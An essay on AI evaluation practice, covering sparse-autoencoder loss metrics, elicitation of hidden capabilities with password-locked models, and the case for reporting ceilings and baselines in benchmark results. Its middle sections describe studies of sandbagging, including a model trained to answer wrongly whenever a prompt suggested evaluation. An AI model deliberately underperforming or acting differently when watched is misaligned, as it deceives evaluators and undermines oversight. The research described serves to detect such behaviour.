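Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million patterns on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, which makes its reconstruction seem almost perfect. They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with that reconstruction. This was 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4, so the missing 1.8% corresponded to 90% of the pretraining compute.

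However, the compute figure makes small increases in loss look large. If the formula DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla also described GPT-4, cutting the compute to a tenth would raise the reducible loss by about 40%, and a 1% rise would correspond to about 6% less compute. Calculating the figure also requires a series of similar models of different sizes, which OpenAI had but many outside researchers don't. The simplest improvement is to publish the two losses and the loss at the floor.

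*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2025) still used the zeroed floor. It rewrote the activity of one part of a layer at a time and divided the resulting rise in loss by the rise from deleting that activity. A score of 0 is perfect, and subtracting the score from 1 gives the loss recovered. Deleting the activity of a single part probably does less damage than deleting everything that passes between two layers, so the floor may be less extreme in this paper.

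An autoencoder that gets a perfect score by recovering all of the loss isn't necessarily useful. Gao and colleagues point out that one with an unlimited dictionary could do this by giving every possible list of numbers its own pattern, which wouldn't explain anything.

### Hiding a skill to see who can find it

To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to measure the model's full ability, which may be greater than what it shows when asked. Trying to draw out that ability is called *elicitation*. It can fail because the prompts are poor or because the model is *sandbagging*, deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. With an ordinary model, nobody can tell how much ability an elicitation method has missed.

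Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created a known ceiling by deliberately hiding a model's skills. They trained a capable model to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the ceiling, and the score without it is the baseline. An evaluator who doesn't have the password then tries to raise the model's score from the baseline to the ceiling.

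Training the locked model on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single example often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. The method fell well short of the ceiling only when the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code.

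Two other results are less reassuring. When a weaker model wrote the examples, the locked model outperformed it but often stayed far below its own ceiling. People who write examples for a model that knows more than they do will be in the weaker model's position. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognize correct answers, recovered most of the skill in coding but did worse in math, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

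Later researchers have used the same design to test other methods. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed the model's internal activity instead of retraining it. They compared its activity when it answered honestly and when it held back, then set a few values to their honest levels. On eleven locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the gap. The figure can exceed 100% because the ceiling is the model's measured score with the password, and a method can beat that slightly by luck or by helping the model in some other way.

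Le and colleagues' method recovered only 44% on one of another team's locked models. It also failed on a harder kind of lock that keeps disrupting the model's activity as it writes. A more practical limitation is that the method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly. The researchers could get these by using the password, but an evaluator who only suspects a hidden skill may not have any.

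One model had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It got 85% of multiple-choice questions right normally and 4% when sandbagging. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the 4% is evidence that the model could identify the correct answers, whereas more careful sandbagging would produce a believable score.

The design was still in use in November 2026. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, switched off a small share of the attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words. In four models told to underperform, this recovered more of the hidden skill than switching off random heads did, and it lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points. The gain varied by model.

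*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combines this design with the weak-to-strong problem. Its supervisors are too weak to check the work fully, but training on examples followed by reinforcement learning still reliably drew out hidden skills in math, science and coding. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and that the sandbagging, which narrow training had created, may be easier to remove than sandbagging a model learned by itself. The same doubt applies to password locks. Unlocking took two to four times as many examples when Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into a small model from the start instead of adding it afterward.

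### A test score as a lower bound

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between a capability that a model exhibits and one that it possesses. An ordinary evaluation measures only the first. If a model scores 40% on a sound test, its own ceiling could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%, so the score is a lower bound on its ability. (A model that has memorized the answers can score above its real ability, which is why the test has to be sound.)

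In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team secretly trained some of five models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them. Prompting did not reliably bring the sandbagging models up to full performance, but training on a single correct example did. This training also raised the scores of some honest models, which made it a poor way to identify sandbagging and showed that those models' original scores were below their ceilings too.

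Tests with a known ceiling can help an evaluator decide how large a safety margin to leave. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that could score 65% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A new model scores 40% at first and 58% after elicitation. If elicitation recovers 90% of the gap between the first score and the model's ceiling, the ceiling is 40 + 18 / 0.9, or 60%, which is below the limit. If it recovers only half, the ceiling is 76%. The developer can estimate the recovery rate on locked models, but has to assume that the new model's hidden skills are about as easy to elicit as theirs.

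Better tools also raise a model's ceiling, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Password-lock experiments test only whether an evaluator can find skills that some prompt would reveal, so even a method that recovers 100% of the gap may miss what the same model could do with new software or further training.

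## Why reports omit the ceiling and what reporting rules ask for

Few published results have a ceiling as clear as the one a password-locked model provides. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page on its November 2026 model, compares five models from three companies on 14 tests. The table's notes list which safeguards were on and how much effort the models used. But the table has no score for random guessing, a person or a perfect system on any test.

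OpenAI mentioned the top of the scale more often when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, writing that the model "saturates" three benchmarks. For one of these, ARC-AGI-3, it also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on how the model compares with people. The table covers six headline results from the two companies.

| Test | Headline result | Comparison the company gives | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
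| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Fable 5.2, 74.2% | Three other models | Experts disputed 18% of the answers in some subjects |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | Fable 5.2, 89.3% | Four other models | The original OSWorld has a human score |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | Fable 5.2, 1785 Elo | Four other models | The scale has no top |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra, 98% | "Saturates" | AI systems have solved every problem at least once |
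| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | "Saturates", and a human reference | Some first-time players beat the human reference |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | "Saturates" | 100% is attainable, if the passes are genuine |

Speed figures also lack a reference point. OpenAI reports that Astra, with an updated harness, completes tasks on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. As with GPU kernels, these ratios depend on how slow the old system was. The time a practiced person needs would be a useful reference, since there is no hardware limit for filling in a form.

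### The argument for stating a ceiling

The argument has three premises:

1. Readers use scores to judge how much room for improvement is left.
2. They can't judge this without knowing the ceiling.
3. Evaluators can often find a usable ceiling at a reasonable cost.

If all three are true, evaluators should report the ceiling along with the evidence for it.

OSWorld 2.1 illustrates the second premise. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%. If the ceiling is 100%, the newer model closed 35% of the remaining gap and has 10.7 points to go. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty and the ceiling is 90%, it closed 89% of the gap and the test is almost used up. Faults on that scale do happen. In the original OSWorld, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that used the Chrome browser. (Anthropic used an offline set of tasks, which should avoid that particular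 fault.)

#### Rankings

The first premise isn't true of every reader. A customer may only want to know which model is best, and a ranking doesn't need a ceiling. The Elo ratings on AA-Briefcase work well for this purpose. Elo is a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1800 and Fable 5.2 is rated 1785, which predicts that Opus 5.5 would win about 52% of their comparisons. But adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so the ratings can't show whether either model's work is good enough to use.

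In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the organization's standard for employees. A manager deciding whether to hand work to a model would want to know this but couldn't learn it from the index. The index lacks a standard of adequate work, which may be well below the ceiling.

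Rankings also become unreliable near the ceiling, where differences between models are mostly noise. Some tables can't be used to rank models at all. Anthropic notes, for example, that different labs' scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, come from different tasks.

#### Unknown optimums

For most tasks nobody knows the optimum, so evaluators can't report an exact ceiling. They can still publish a proved bound, the best known result with its date, or an estimate with its assumptions, as OWE-Bench does.

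An easy first step is to run a solver program that has access to the answer key, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. This shows only that a solver who already knows the answers can get full marks. SWE-bench Verified had a working solution to every problem, yet a solver that hadn't seen those solutions could reach only about 84%. Evaluators therefore also need to examine the tasks that strong models keep failing.

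Some ceilings can't be estimated from the available data. Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's exploratory biology tests, gives a model a hypothesis and the details of an experiment, and asks how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for it from seven academics, according to the passages quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Chance limits how well anyone could do on this test, and 21 results are far too few to estimate that limit. Forecasts from biologists who hadn't seen the results would be a better reference.

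#### Cost

Human studies can be expensive, but some are cheap. METR's RE-Bench used 71 eight-hour attempts by experts, and those 568 hours would cost about $57,000 at $100 an hour. The 342 human attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games cost roughly $5,200 at ARC Prize's rate of about $13 per attempt plus bonuses. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than three times as much.

The cost of human studies is also a poor reason to leave out a ceiling. Those studies measure human performance, and an evaluator can often find a ceiling without testing anyone.

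#### Wrong ceilings

A wrong ceiling can mislead readers more than no ceiling at all, but the risk depends on the kind of score. If a score is a percentage and the report gives no ceiling, readers will assume 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the true ceiling was about 84%, so an estimate would have had to be below about 68% to be further off than that assumption.

Scores in money or points have no default maximum. Readers who see that an agent earned $16,484 on Vending-Bench 2 probably won't assume a particular ceiling, so a poor estimate of it could leave them worse off than no estimate. Depending on which plausible ceiling is used, that result is anywhere from 13% to 46% of the maximum. It makes sense to publish that range or only the raw score, rather than a single percentage.

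#### Scores that look nearly finished

Reporting that a model reached 95% of the ceiling can mislead readers into thinking it has almost mastered the task. This worry is harder to answer because it applies even when the ceiling is correct. The last few percent may be the hardest, and the test may cover only the easy part of a job. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, another test in Anthropic's table, so a high score at operating a computer doesn't mean that a model can do most of the work people do with one.

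Leaving out the ceiling doesn't solve this problem, because a score of 89.3% makes the task look nearly solved even when no ceiling is given. It is better to write "95% of the highest possible score on this test" and describe what the test leaves out.

The argument for reporting a ceiling is strong for tests scored in percent. For open-ended scores, it supports reporting a range or a dated best known result, and sometimes only the raw score.

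### Are incentives to blame?

An honest evaluator could have any of these reasons for leaving out the ceiling. Companies also have a motive to leave out unflattering information, because they want their models to look good, but there is little evidence that they do so.

OpenAI's announcement is consistent with the suspicion, because it uses the word "saturates" for three tests on which Astra scored 98% or more. But a company with no wish to mislead would also mention reaching the top of a scale, because that is news.

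There is better evidence that leaving out baselines makes a product look more useful than it is. *AI Agents That Matter* reports that simply calling a language model several times could beat complex agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at a much lower cost. This doesn't show that any developer left out the comparison on purpose, and it concerns baselines, not ceilings.

Companies often have an incentive to report ceilings rather than omit them, because a ceiling below 100% makes a model look better, as it did for the top score on SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark developers may have the opposite incentive, since a test on which every model does badly attracts more attention than one that is nearly solved. They might therefore be slow to look for errors that lower the ceiling.

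Lack of space isn't a convincing explanation either. The system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic describes the model's safety tests, is 319 pages long according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, so it had room for two extra columns.

Developers may share some of the missing information privately, which helps the organizations that receive it but not the public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organizations such as national AI safety institutes.

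Habit seems to explain more of these omissions than deceit. A fair test of the incentive theory would be to collect many announcements and check whether companies leave out known reference points more often when those points make the results look worse.

### What audits of benchmarks found

A company can't easily report a floor or a human score if the benchmark's developers never measured one. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found large differences in quality. Most of the benchmarks didn't make their results easy to replicate. Most also didn't report whether differences between scores were statistically significant, so readers can't tell whether two models near the ceiling really differ.

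Zhu and colleagues' 2025 audit of ten agent benchmarks looked at reference points directly. The table collects three of its grades for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Reports a non-AI baseline | Reports a trivial agent | Has a program or reference solution for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | No | Yes |
| SWE-Lancer | No | No | Yes |
| KernelBench | No | No | Yes |
| τ-bench | No | No | Yes |
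| Cybench | Yes | No | Yes |
| MLE-bench | Yes | No | Yes |
| BIRD | Yes | No | No |
| WebArena | Yes | No | No |
| OSWorld | Yes | No | No |
| GAIA | Yes | Yes | No |

Six of the ten had a human or other non-AI baseline, but only one had a result for a trivial agent, which takes much less work to measure. Even that one, GAIA, is doubtful because its "trivial agent" is a search engine, which is a reasonable baseline but does much more than an agent that does nothing. The omission mattered for τ-bench, where an agent that returned empty answers beat one built on GPT-4o.

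Some of the grades are debatable. KernelBench compares every result with PyTorch, which people wrote, so it arguably has a non-AI baseline. The last column also mixes strong and weak evidence. For KernelBench, the PyTorch code proves that a correct program exists but not how fast one could be. For MLE-bench, which uses old machine learning competitions, the auditors accepted any competition entry as a solution, and an ordinary entry is far from the best one. So the six benchmarks in that column have a starting point for finding a ceiling, but not all of them have a known one.

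### What the rules ask for

Zhu and colleagues' checklist has 43 items, 13 of them on reporting, and UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* gives the exact wording. Two of the reporting items concern reference points. One covers the human reference: "Reports results of non-AI baselines (e.g., human experts)." The other covers publishing the floor, which is the score of a trivial agent, such as one that takes no action. No item requires developers to report the ceiling. The closest is in the part about task design: "Benchmark includes an Oracle solver that can automatically solve all challenges." A developer can satisfy it without publishing any number. Zhu and colleagues' model report for BIRD, a test of database skills, shows how to satisfy all 13 reporting items, and it also omits the ceiling. One more item would fix this, for example "Reports the best attainable score, or an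 estimate of it with the evidence."

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers a narrower subject in more detail, with 28 criteria in six categories. Its developers wrote it because reports on chemical and biological tests often gave outsiders too little information to judge the tests' quality. Under its criteria for the human reference, companies should report who the participants were and how their test differed from the AI's. A company could do this and still leave readers unsure whether a perfect score was possible.

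Government guidance is at an early stage. The July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) recommends human baselines but lists the interpretation of results as out of scope. This omission is awkward because baselines are useful mainly for interpreting results. The guide also leaves agent evaluations to other documents, although their ceilings are the hardest to guess.

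The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this field as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary and offers its authors' research on how reliably agents perform.

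### When a threshold is the better reference

Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, check whether a model's ability has crossed a certain threshold. The best possible score may be far above that threshold.

Suppose experts decide that a model scoring 40% on such a test would be a serious danger, and that a perfect system would score 95%. A model that scores 45% has passed the danger threshold, but a normalized score makes it look mediocre because it is less than halfway to the ceiling. Improving from 45% to 90% might not change what the company has to do about the model.

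OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organizes its tests this way, with separate entries in its contents list for tests of "High" biological capabilities and tests of "Critical" ones, a more dangerous level. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for AI self-improvement. These ratings are more informative to a reader worried about misuse than a percentage of the optimum would be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 similarly ties a virology test to a level called CB-1. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses levels, called systemic risk tiers, which it defines by what a model can do.

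Ceilings still matter for these tests. If faulty questions limit even an expert to 70% and the danger threshold is 75%, no model could legitimately reach the threshold, so every model would pass, however dangerous it was. Evaluators should therefore check that the threshold is below the ceiling.

A test with a low ceiling can also fail to separate two levels of danger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a model much better at hacking could not score higher. A perfect score can show that a model has reached the level the test was designed for, but not how far beyond it the model is, so ruling out the next level requires a harder test.

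The threshold also needs evidence. A threshold of 40% means little unless someone has shown that people with access to a model that scores 40% get measurably further than people without one. The most useful baseline is what the same people can do with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

### A reporting template

An eight-row table could give readers most of what they need. The example uses BIRD, in which a system turns a plain-English question into a database query. All the numbers come from Zhu and colleagues' paper or from simple arithmetic on its figures. The result is the best on their 2025 leaderboard, from CHASE-SQL, a system that used Google's Gemini.

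| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw score, with its uncertainty | 74.9%, give or take about 2 points |
| Floor | 0%, from an agent that does nothing |
| Baseline | 73.5%, from the next-best system |
| Human reference, with test conditions | 92.96%, from an expert in the query language (time limit and tools not stated) |
| Ceiling | About 88%, with a range of 86–91% |
| Evidence for the ceiling | A check of 500 tasks found errors in 11.65% of the official answers |
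| Likely direction of error | Too low, because a faulty official query can still return the right data |
| Headroom and normalized score | About 13 points; 85% of the ceiling, with a range of 82–88% |

The range for the ceiling reflects only the size of the sample. With 500 tasks, an error rate of 11.65% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points.

The completed table shows that the expert scored higher than the estimated ceiling, a conflict that the leaderboard alone does not show. The checkers may have counted some harmless errors, or the expert may have answered a different set of questions. If the expert's score is comparable, the ceiling is at least 93% and the system has reached at most 81% of it.

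Zhu and colleagues use the same error rate to correct the score itself, and they move it in the other direction. They assume that 11.65% of all verdicts are wrong, whether the verdict is a pass or a fail. This turns some passes into failures and a smaller number of failures into passes:

0.749 × 0.8835 + 0.251 × 0.1165 = 0.69

The system's corrected score is therefore 69%, with a 95% interval from 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

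That assumption seems wrong for most faulty answer keys. When the official answer is wrong, a system usually passes only by making the same mistake, so most of the faulty tasks should be among its failures. If every faulty task fails a correct answer and none passes a wrong one, the system's real success rate is 0.749 / 0.8835, or 85%. The real rate could be between 69% and 85%, since a system trained on similar data may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Narrowing that range would require counting how many of the faulty tasks the system passed.
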